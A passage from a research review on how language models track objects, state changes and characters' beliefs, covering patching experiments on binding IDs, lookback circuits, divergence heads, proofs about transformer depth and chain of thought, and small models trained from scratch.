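| Object removed, then put in another box | CodeLlama-13B | 62 | 24 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 50 |

The repairs are good evidence that the marker causes many of the errors in the first two kinds of text. In the third, the model also has to account for which operation came last, and erasing the marker can't provide that information. The 50% for Llama-3.1-70B is based on only about three errors, so it means little.

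The model seems to handle a move as a removal plus an addition, marking the object as removed and tying it to its new box. If the removal marker makes the object a less likely answer for every box, the new tie presumably has to outweigh the marker when the question is about the new box.

Tang and colleagues couldn't find which attention heads carry the removal marker's effect to the answer. Scores for removed objects dropped similarly in most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested, including some without special training on code. But they erased the marker only in CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-70B, so only these two models provide evidence that it causes the drop.

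### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how a language model tracks objects that swap places. The prompt describes a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then a swap of the contents of R and S, and ends with a question about what R contains. The model could rewrite the bindings right after the swap, tying R to the sock before the question comes, or it could keep the original bindings and apply the swap only when it looks up the answer.

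Oh and Demberg describe the second option with binding IDs, the markers that tie an object to its box. Let Box R and the rabbit have ID 0, Box S and the sock ID 1, and Box T and the toy ID 2. To answer a question about a box, the model applies a function $\rho$ to that box's ID. Swapping the contents of R and S gives $\rho(0) = 1$, $\rho(1) = 0$ and $\rho(2) = 2$. For a question about Box R, the model therefore looks for the object with ID 1 in the original description and finds the sock, whose ID has not changed.

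Patching in Gemma-2-9B supported this account. Information about the sock went straight from the word "sock" in the description to the last token. If the model had rewritten the bindings after the swap, this information should have passed through an updated representation of Box R.

The researchers also copied vectors from a text with different bindings. When they patched the period after the swap, the answer shifted mainly for one box. When they patched the colon after "Answer", it shifted more strongly and for all three boxes. The stronger effect at the colon is expected because the colon comes right before the answer. The limited effect at the period is more informative, because if the period held a complete updated record, patching it should have changed the answer for every box. But the model could spread such a record over several tokens, which this test would miss.

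Path patching then identified a circuit of 38 attention heads out of 672. The circuit picked the right object with 0.89 accuracy when the other heads' outputs were replaced by averages, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. Guessing among three objects would give about 0.33. In three other models, circuits with 4% to 11% of the heads scored 0.71 to 0.91. The circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored lowest, but the full model also scored only 0.71.

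One group of heads seemed to work as a pointer, directing the model to the right object. To test this, Oh and Demberg copied only the heads' attention pattern from a source text to the original text, not the information the heads read at those positions. The source text lists Box S first, with an egg, and Box R second, with a tree. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, so the heads should attend to the first object in the list. The first object in the original text is the rabbit, and copying the attention pattern raised the score for "rabbit" by 6.79.

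The content control checks whether the patch carries over the other text's answer. Its source text keeps the boxes in their original order but uses different objects, so the answer is "egg" and the heads should still attend to the second place. Copying the attention pattern raised the score for "egg" by only 0.26. The group of heads therefore works as a pointer, selecting a place to read from. The corresponding groups in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly, but the one in Llama-3.2-3B did not.

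Oh and Demberg also tested whether these heads find the place by matching IDs. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the ID in the query redirected the attention to the other box or its object in 47% of cases, and changing the IDs in the keys did so in 31%. Making both changes reduced this to 12%, close to the 6% for a random change, as matching predicts. In the two Llama models, the changes didn't cancel out, and most of the effect came from the keys. Different models may therefore apply the swap at the question but differ in how they compare IDs.

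### Why some decoders recover the whole situation

Tang et al. and Oh and Demberg used different models and operations but reached the same main conclusion, that models keep the original bindings and combine them with the changes when they process the question. The similarity between the circuits they found is weaker support, because both studies built on the search method and groups of heads from Prakash et al.

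Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used simple stories in which people walk between rooms and pick up or drop objects. A linear probe predicted the objects' locations with 42.0% accuracy from Qwen2.5-7B's vectors at the end of each sentence. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1%.

This decoder first works out each person's location $P$ and each object's holder $H$. It then computes the location $O$ of object $o$ after sentence $t$ with a fixed rule:

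$$O_{o,t} = \begin{cases} P_{H_{o,t},\,t} & \text{if someone holds } o \\ O_{o,t-1} & \text{if nobody holds } o \end{cases}$$

If Mary is carrying a football and walks into the garden, the football is in the garden too. If she drops it and leaves, it stays there.

The decoder carries people's locations and objects' holders forward from sentence to sentence and uses each new vector to determine what has changed. When Liu removed this link between sentences but kept the rule, accuracy fell to 46.2%. The vector after "Mary went to the garden" apparently indicates that Mary moved, but much of the information about where everyone else is comes from what the decoder has carried forward. Accuracy was still 97.3% when the decoder could use only the sentences read so far, so its success doesn't depend on later sentences.

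Liu's results are therefore compatible with Tang and colleagues' account. Liu showed that the model's vectors contain enough information to reconstruct the situation with the decoder's help, but not that any single vector contains all of it. Liu also didn't alter the vectors, so the results don't show which of this information the model uses.

The type of network explains part of the difference from the 2021 study. The encoders in BART and T5 have no causal mask, so their representation of the words "the second beaker" can include information from a later instruction to drain it. This is why Li and colleagues could find a beaker's final state in the representation of its first description. The models that Tang and colleagues studied have a causal mask, so their representations of those early words can only encode the initial state.

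### Whether larger or newer models might differ

Larger models can be very good at following changes in ordinary stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a bag and a drawer, then asked where one of the objects ended up. People who had to name the place were right 87.2% of the time in the simplest stories and 65.0% of the time in the most complex ones they saw. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right at every level. A model from the older Pythia family, with only 410 million parameters, reached human-level accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation.

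Some researchers argue that earlier studies overestimated how large a model must be, and how much code it must be trained on, to track entities, because the box task resembles running a program. Replacing the objects with made-up words or unlikely items such as "happiness" changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing where such objects usually go.

However, a model can reach high accuracy on these stories without keeping a running record. In the published examples, the answer is always the last place the text gives for the object, so a model can find it by retrieving the latest sentence about the object. The box task asks for everything in a box, so the model may need to use several sentences and must leave out objects that are no longer there. Drożdż and Heilbron note that their results don't identify the method the models use.

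Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in these intervention studies, made fewer removal errors than CodeLlama-13B in all three kinds of text, but it didn't clearly use a different method. It used the same removal marker, and probes still couldn't read the whole situation from its last token. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the strongest commercial models, which might work differently.

Transformers can learn to apply changes step by step, as toy models trained only on rearrangements do. Tang and colleagues suggest that language models may not need to do this for the texts in their study, because every operation names the object it affects. Kim and Schuster had tested an operation that moves "the contents" of one box to another without naming them. To track what moved, a model must first determine what was in the first box. GPT-3.5 handled some of these texts, but its accuracy soon approached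 chance as the number of operations grew. Probing a stronger model right after such an operation would be a better test of whether it updates its record before a question is asked.

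## Interventions on stories with false beliefs

If models apply changes only when they are asked a question, as Tang and colleagues found, then answering a question about a character's belief takes an extra step. To answer where Alice thinks the peach is, a model must separate the changes she knows about from those she doesn't. Test scores and belief probes don't show how it does this.

### Lookbacks

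Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the full computation from story to answer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt states that characters have beliefs only about what they do or observe, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. The correct answer is therefore "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what she believes the bottle contains.

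Nobody in this story has a false belief, because nothing changes once the containers are full. The story tests whether a model separates knowledge from ignorance, which is simpler than the problem in the peach story.

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern of retrieval several times over and call it a lookback. It has four parts:

- The **source** is a piece of reference information at an early token, such as the ordering ID "second character" at "Carla".
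- The **address** is a copy of the source at a later token, next to something the model may need.
- The **payload** is the thing it may need.
- The **pointer** is another copy of the source, at the token where the model needs the payload.

The mechanism uses two copies of the same information, an address stored with the payload and a pointer stored at a later token. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. When the two match, the head copies the payload to the later token.

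For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", Llama uses two lookbacks in a row:

1. In layers 20 to 34, "Carla" and "cup" in the story carry the IDs "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, "coffee" holds copies of both IDs as an address. Its payload is a third ID, "second drink".
3. By layer 34, copies of the first two IDs have reached the final token, a colon, by way of "Carla" and "cup" in the question. They match the address at "coffee" and bring back "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
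4. In layers 34 to 52, the colon holds "second drink", which now serves as a pointer itself.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, this pointer matches the same ID at "coffee" and brings back the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

If the question is about Carla and the bottle, the pointer combines "second character" with "first object". Neither drink has that address, which is presumably why the model answers "unknown".

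### An answer that is right for neither text

The best evidence for step 4 comes from a patch at the colon. The original text is the story above and the question about Carla's cup, so the right answer is "coffee". In the source text, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink, so the right answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the colon's vector from the source run into the original run, one layer at a time.

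| Layer of the patch | Llama's answer | What the copied vector seems to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | The ID "first drink" |
| After 56 | tea | The word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer for the original story and doesn't occur in the source story. If the vector had held the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". If it had held "Carla" and "cup", the model would have found Carla's cup in the original story and answered "coffee". The model answers "beer" only if the vector holds "the first drink". After layer 56, the vector holds the word itself, and the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories.

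This is the positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists. Since it is imprecise in the middle of long lists, a model reading a story with 20 characters might depend much more on the other two mechanisms.

Two further patches support the binding lookback. In the first, the source text had the same two sentences in reverse order, and the researchers replaced the vector at each drink with the vector at the same drink in the source run. The words stayed the same, but "beer" now had the address for the second character and second object. When asked about Carla's cup, the model switched its answer to "beer", most reliably when the vectors were replaced in layers 33 to 38.

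The second patch changed the IDs at the characters and containers in the story. When the researchers held the drinks' vectors fixed, the answer switched. When they let those vectors update, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the address and the pointer had changed together and still matched. Feng and Steinhardt had seen changes cancel in the same way when they shifted the markers of both names and countries.

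Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly without a patch, so the results describe only how Llama reaches correct answers. Of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues screened, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored above 80% both on this version and on a harder one about who can see whom. The patches gave similar results in the two models other than Llama-3-70B, but the researchers narrowed the patches down to particular directions only in Llama-3-70B.

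### Who can see whom

The harder version adds two sentences, for instance that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that she can't observe his. Bob should then know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback. At the sentence about who can observe whom, the model creates a *visibility ID*, a marker for the relation between the observer and the observed. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer.

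To test this, they started with a story in which one character can't see the other, so the answer is "unknown", and copied in vectors from a story in which the character can see the other. The patch was meant to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would then know about.

| Tokens patched | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about seeing | 10 to 23 |
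| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onward |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch works without the other. Prakash and colleagues explain that patching only one side leaves a new address with an old pointer, or the reverse, so the two don't match. This is plausible, but a plain transfer of information could produce the same result. If several attention heads moved the information in stages across those layers, each patch alone would affect only some of the stages.

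It is also uncertain what information the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the payload is the ordering ID of the observed character, which the model could then use to find what that character did. As evidence, they report that blocking attention from the second of the two sentences about seeing to earlier text weakened the effect even after layer 15. The characters' ordering IDs should already have been in place by then, so the model seems to collect more information from the story at that sentence. But with only two characters, a payload meaning "Carla", "the other person" or "Bob knows everything" would lead to the same answer.

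Adding a third character could separate these possibilities. All three models could handle three characters when no character saw another, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did so with the same two lookbacks. None of the models consistently solved the version in which characters saw others. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the part of the account that most concerns other minds.

The researchers also tried some of their patches on BigToM, which does contain false beliefs, such as Noor's about the oat milk. In Llama-3-70B, the colon again held a pointer, in layers 33 to 51. Copying it from a story whose answer was the first-mentioned state changed the model's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk". However, the pointer used different directions from those in the restaurant stories. Its meaning is also less clear, because oat milk is both the first state mentioned in Noor's story and the outdated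 one, so the pointer could mean "first" or "before the change".

### Heads that signal an outdated belief

Sahin and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that represent this second meaning, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob then drives it to Juniper Lane. If Alice sees the move, she will look for it on Juniper Lane, but if she misses the move, her belief will be false and she will look on Elm Avenue.

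To separate divergence from the answer, they paired texts that both have "Elm Avenue" as the correct answer. In the target text, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice doesn't see it move. In the source text, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and she does. They then copied the output of a single attention head at the last token from the source run to the target run. If the head carries only the answer, copying its output should change nothing. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is up to date, the copy should push the model toward "Juniper Lane", which, like "beer", is wrong for both texts.

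They repeated this for all 1,920 heads, using three kinds of story. The heads that carried divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. In other pairs, divergence stayed the same but the answer changed. These pairs pointed to a later group of heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46, that fetches the answer. The two groups shared only five heads.

When divergence and the answer both changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when only one of them changed. Across all heads, the sums and the actual effects correlated at .98, compared with .81 for the divergence effects alone and .72 for the answer effects alone. In Gemma-2-27B-it, the correlation with the sum was .99. Because the groups barely overlap, this mostly means that a head has about the same effect whether or not the other property changes. The effects don't add exactly, since in the best fit for Qwen the answer effects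 counted for only 0.79 of their original size.

### Photographs and Python

The same heads responded to two tasks that don't involve beliefs. In the first, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck is in the photograph. The psychologist Zaitchik introduced such "false photographs" in 1990 as a comparison for false beliefs. The second task is a few lines of Python. If a program sets `b = a.copy()` and then changes an item in the list `a`, the list `b` keeps the old item. If it sets `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

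Across all heads, the divergence effects in belief stories correlated at .76 with those for photographs and .87 with those for code. The researchers then steered 22 of the divergence heads. They took the average difference between up-to-date and outdated cases in one task and added it to the heads' outputs in another, which should push the model toward the alternative answer. In the table, 100% is the effect of steering a task with the differences taken from that same task.

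| Directions taken from | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photographs | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

In belief stories, directions from photographs moved the scores 23.2 logits toward the alternative answer, compared with 20.9 for directions from belief stories and 15.6 for code. These figures are net of the effect of random directions. The photograph directions had the largest effect even though the researchers had estimated the belief directions from the same stories they tested them on, which should have favored the belief directions. Shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the effect to less than one logit. Transfer in the other columns was weaker, so the three tasks share part of a signal but probably not all of it.

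A large shift in scores doesn't always change the answer. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues steered the residual stream just before the last layers. When they added the false-belief direction to true-belief stories, the model named the outdated place 31% of the time. Subtracting it from false-belief stories moved the scores by 13.5 logits on average, but the model named the current place only 5% of the time.

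In stories with a false belief, the later heads normally attend more to the old location, but after the same subtraction they attended more to the current one. Restoring these heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in scores for false beliefs and 58% for true ones. So the signal works partly by redirecting attention, but in the false-belief stories most of its effect seems to come through other mechanisms.

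The belief and photograph stories have the same ambiguity as Noor's, since the outdated location always comes first. In the Python task, Sahin and colleagues could vary the right item's position in the list. The divergence heads' outputs grouped by whether `b` was a copy, and position explained them much less well. This makes "outdated" a more likely meaning than "first", though only the code results test it directly.

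### Whether belief has machinery of its own

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* describes a debate over whether models learn "social-world models" that generalize or shortcuts that work only in narrow contexts. The divergence heads fit neither description well, because they generalize far beyond false-belief stories, but to things that aren't social.

In people, brain scans have repeatedly found a region that responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence of specialized machinery for thinking about minds, though some dispute it. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 20 language models. They compared the activity of each unit (a single number in a layer's output) in stories about mental states with its activity in control stories,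 including ones about false photographs. They then set to zero the units whose activity differed most, which made up no more than 1% of the total.

The intervention lowered scores both on theory-of-mind tests and on tests of pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as "suggestive" evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of test also correlated at .68.

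The evidence for shared social mechanisms is weak, however. Setting equally many of the least responsive units to zero did much of the same damage. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, performance on theory-of-mind tests dropped by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in this control. Pragmatic reasoning dropped by 0.30, only 0.07 more than in the control. The harm to pragmatic reasoning didn't clearly exceed the harm to general language ability, and units selected using stories about communicative intent, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, didn't have the predicted effect. In some of the models, accuracy on the box task also fell by a similar amount, so the units may serve entity tracking as much as reasoning about minds.

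These results don't contradict those of Sahin and colleagues. Comparing beliefs with photographs subtracts whatever the two have in common, so it would tend to miss a head that marks both as outdated. Sahin and colleagues designed their patches to find what the tasks share, and those patches could miss a component used only for beliefs.

A third line of work also suggests that models use general machinery. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* finds that, in the texts where Anna believes that a red cup is blue, a small part of the vector at the question's last token determines whether the model reports belief or reality. The researchers copied that part from a text about someone's belief about another object, involving a third color, into runs where the model normally answered "red". The model then answered "blue" every time, never the third color, so the copied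 part selects whose version of the facts to report but doesn't supply the color. Removing this part during an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%.

Its companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tests whether this selector is specific to belief. It identifies directions that control the answer for one kind of departure from fact, such as "if things were different", and applies them to other kinds, including beliefs, movies and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind, the directions scored .71 to .89 in three models. Belief wasn't distinct from the other kinds. But the models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, which in the first paper couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen. The result therefore covers beliefs that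 the text states outright.

### What this means for theory of mind

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know? (2022)* noted early on that a model's success on false-belief tasks could mean either that the model implicitly represents what others believe or that the task is a poor test of that ability. The interventions help somewhat in deciding between these explanations.

These results are evidence against the idea that models merely recall a familiar plot. A memorized story about Sally and her marble doesn't explain why heads found in belief stories also respond to a copied Python list, or why a patch produces a systematic answer that fits neither text. Sahin and colleagues add that models could still be using a template, but it would have to be very abstract.

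These results also don't support the stronger claim that models have mechanisms dedicated to reasoning about minds. The binding and answer lookbacks would work equally well for answering "What did Carla put in the cup?", which doesn't involve belief. As Sahin and colleagues acknowledge, finding general mechanisms doesn't rule out specialized ones elsewhere in the model.

Using general machinery to track beliefs isn't evidence that a model lacks a theory of mind, unless the term requires specialized parts. A more useful standard is whether the model connects beliefs to their causes and effects. There is reasonable evidence that it connects them to their causes. In a story from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol sees changed the model's answer about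 her belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer. The connection from beliefs to their effects looks weaker, since Gu and colleagues found that models often recognize what a character doesn't know but then mispredict what the character will do.

### How the accounts fit together

Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal and the lookbacks are two stages of one process. The divergence heads determine whether the model should report the old value or the current one, and a lookback then finds the right token. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* proposes a similar division, in which a lookback determines what a character believes and a selector at the question controls whether the model reports it.

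In all three accounts, the choice is separate from the content and much of the processing happens at the question, but nobody has shown that the accounts describe the same components. The stories also differ. The restaurant story has two containers whose contents never change, while the food truck story has one object that is in two places at different times. A direct comparison is possible because Prakash and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues both ran experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Switching off the divergence heads and repeating the visibility patches would show whether the visibility lookback depends on those heads.

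The main limitation of a divergence signal for keeping several viewpoints apart is that it doesn't identify whose belief is outdated. Suppose Alice last saw the truck on Elm Avenue, Carol last saw it on Juniper Lane, and it is now on Oak Street. Both beliefs are outdated, so the model can't use the signal alone to determine which street to name for each character. The ordering IDs in a lookback could link each belief to a character, but Sahin and colleagues haven't yet tested stories with more than one outdated belief.

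### Beyond simple stories

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short templates with one or two relevant characters and at most one change. Sahin and colleagues point out that they haven't tested characters who receive several updates in turn, for example by seeing an object move and later hearing, wrongly, that it is back in its old place. They also haven't intervened on the divergence heads in the more varied stories from ExploreToM.

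*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports two findings on beliefs about beliefs, each from a single model, and calls them preliminary. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions controlling the answer about what Ben thinks also controlled the answer about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, at 90% of their original strength. In Qwen2.5-14B, the nested question had its own selector.

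Its behavioral tests also show that success on one kind of story may not carry over to another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 88% of nested questions correctly when one character was wrong about a fact. When the false belief came from someone moving an object, the model's accuracy fell to between 57% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two places. Its answers in these stories mostly followed the order in which the story mentioned the places.

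## Evidence from proofs and from models trained from scratch

Qwen3-32B doesn't use its copy of the previous character's trait to answer direct questions, and CodeLlama removes an object from every box at once. These limits could come from the transformer architecture, in which case more training wouldn't help, or from training data that gave the models no reason to learn a better method. It's hard to tell which from experiments on finished models. Proofs can help because they cover every possible setting of a model's weights. Researchers can also train small models from scratch and vary only the data or only the architecture.

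### Storing two bindings in one vector

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes a long debate over whether neural networks can bind without built-in operations for it. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product binding. It represents a pair of items by multiplying every number in one item's vector by every number in the other's, and several pairs by adding the results.

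Take "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where "food" is the first token that could hold both bindings. Let Alice be (1, 1), Bob (1, −1), "prepares" (3, 1) and "consumes" (1, 2). The two products and their sum are

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{prepares, Alice}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{consumes, Bob}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

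A model could store this matrix at "food" as the vector (4, 2, 3, −1). To find out what Alice does, it multiplies the matrix by her vector and divides by 2, the squared length of that vector:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the vector for "prepares". Doing the same with Bob's vector gives (1, 2), the vector for "consumes". Swapping the two verbs changes the stored vector to (4, −2, 3, 1), so the two sentences have different representations. Adding the four original vectors would give (6, 3) for both sentences.

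The method takes up a lot of space. Exact retrieval requires names at right angles to each other, and vectors of two numbers allow only two such names. The product of two vectors of 100 numbers has 10,000 entries, more than twice the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama-3-8B's vectors. A network can save space by using names at nearly right angles, but retrieval then becomes less exact. Still, the example shows that a single vector can hold two bindings, so having only one vector at "food" doesn't mean a model must fail on such sentences.

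Qwen's two slots don't look like an exact tensor product. If the model multiplied each trait by one vector for "current" and another for "previous", any two traits would be as similar in one slot as in the other. But the similarities Bogdan and Lindsey measured in the two slots match only weakly.

### How many changes a fixed number of layers can follow

Tracking a changing situation is a different problem, because the effect of each change may depend on the changes before it. Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly and a model must predict where each one ends up. The list of shuffles can be any length, but the model has a fixed number of layers to process it.

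*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what has been proved about this limit. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve when the number of gates grows moderately with the input and the depth stays fixed. Tracking three cups is in this class, but tracking five probably isn't. The claim about five cups depends on a conjecture (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) that mathematicians widely believe but haven't proved.

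The limit concerns lists of unbounded length, and a model with a moderate number of layers can still handle long ones. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can track $n$ changes of this kind with

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. The method works like a knockout tournament. The model combines neighboring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours and so on, so doubling the number of shuffles adds only one round. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 layers are enough for about 260,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding up.)

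Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects. They recorded the longest sequence that the best model of each size could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the formula. Doubling the width of the vectors helped far less, adding only about seven rearrangements in models with six layers. So for this task, the trained models were about as efficient as the proof allows.

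*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on chains of lookups in which each lookup needs the result of the one before. A transformer with $L$ layers can't do $L$ such lookups unless its size grows substantially with the length of the text, whereas a small one with $L+1$ layers can. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture, but it does depend on the causal mask, which prevents the computation at earlier tokens from using a query that comes later.

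We can conclude little from this result about models of realistic size. It applies only if the product of the number of attention heads, the size of each head, and the bits of precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the length of the text in tokens and $L$ is the number of layers. For two layers and a million tokens, this bound is about 1.06, which every real model exceeds.

### Which kinds of change are hard

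*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes into four levels of difficulty. The box examples are adapted from its code examples.

| Level | In code | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set once | `let x = 4` | The peach is in Box 1 and never moves |
| 2. Overwritten with a stated value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The peach is now in Box 2 |
| 3. Depends on its own old value | `x = x + 5` | Move the peach two boxes to the right |
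| 4. Depends on other things | `x = y` | Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 3 |

An idealized transformer can track the first three kinds of change in inputs of any length. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is right, it can't do so for the fourth. With less precise numbers it can track fewer kinds, and in one version of the theory only the first.

The operations that Tang and colleagues studied belong to the second level, because each one specifies the object and its destination. This fits their suspicion that models did not need to update a record step by step. Oh and Demberg's prompts contained only one swap, and the theoretical limit matters only when many swaps accumulate.

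The paper's benchmark, StateBench, tests all four levels. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. At these lengths, transformers learned the first two levels well but never fully learned the fourth. Recurrent models called Gated DeltaNets, which update a stored matrix at every token, learned all four. They remained accurate on the first three levels for sequences of up to 64,000 changes. The models had the same size and data, so the architecture does matter here. Depth may explain part of the difference because, by the trend in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, a transformer would need about 23 layers to follow 256 rearrangements.

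Ordinary training on text didn't produce the harder abilities in the open models tested. On the fourth level, two Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing at any length, even though one contains recurrent layers that can in theory solve this level. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two levels, but on the third and fourth their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

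### Writing the intermediate steps out

Writing down intermediate results lets a model get around the limit set by its number of layers. If it writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle, each new step needs only the last written order and the next shuffle. The model also runs each written token through all its layers, so the number of consecutive steps it can perform is no longer fixed.

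What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes. An earlier paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), proves that a transformer can follow any system with finitely many states, including the five cups, if the number of steps it writes is proportional to the length of the input. If the conjecture holds, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the length (about ten steps for a thousand shuffles) isn't enough, because it leaves the model within TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. One layer can do Chen and colleagues' task by writing $L$ steps, while $L$ layers aren't enough without writing.

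These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a trained model writes the right steps. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the calculation. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would get 2,000 steps in a row right only about 14% of the time. This could contribute to the frontier models' failures on long StateBench problems.

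### Varied data and the emergence of markers

Binding needs few steps, so the limit on depth doesn't explain why some models develop abstract markers and others don't. Li and Webb studied this by training small networks from scratch. In the main task, each prompt contained a three-token example of the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a second sequence with the same pattern. After "cup dog dog pen map", the correct next token is "map", because the example follows ABB.

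The third token shows which pattern applies. It has the role A in an ABA example and the role B in an ABB example. To test whether a network represented this role separately from the word, Li and Webb swapped it:

1. They averaged the vectors at the third token over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts.
2. In a new ABB prompt, they subtracted the ABB average at that token and added the ABA average, in every layer. The words stayed the same.
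3. They checked whether the answer changed to the one that the other pattern requires, here "pen".

The flip rate is the percentage of prompts in which this happened. The table compares transformers trained on the least varied data with those trained on more varied data.

| What varied | Least varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
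| Share of words that only ever had one role | All | about 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The first row is the least surprising, since networks trained on 200 examples failed on new prompts anyway. The second row is more informative. All of its networks answered ordinary new prompts correctly, but those trained on words with fixed roles could rely on the words instead of the pattern. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed.

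Some networks developed markers long after they had learned to answer correctly. With a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy first reached 95%, and the rate rose only much later in training. A two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% at the same accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network couldn't represent the statistical shortcut that the larger one used first.

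They then removed parts of the architecture that might help with binding. Flip rates stayed at 100% when queries, keys and values shared one matrix, and averaged about 90% when a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys. An MLP with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

A second task required binding entities to attributes, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the two pairs' markers at the final "Bob" should change the answer to "friendly". It did so 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five words and close to 100% of the time with larger ones. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when each word kept the same role, entity or attribute, throughout training. The plain perceptron again reached 100%.

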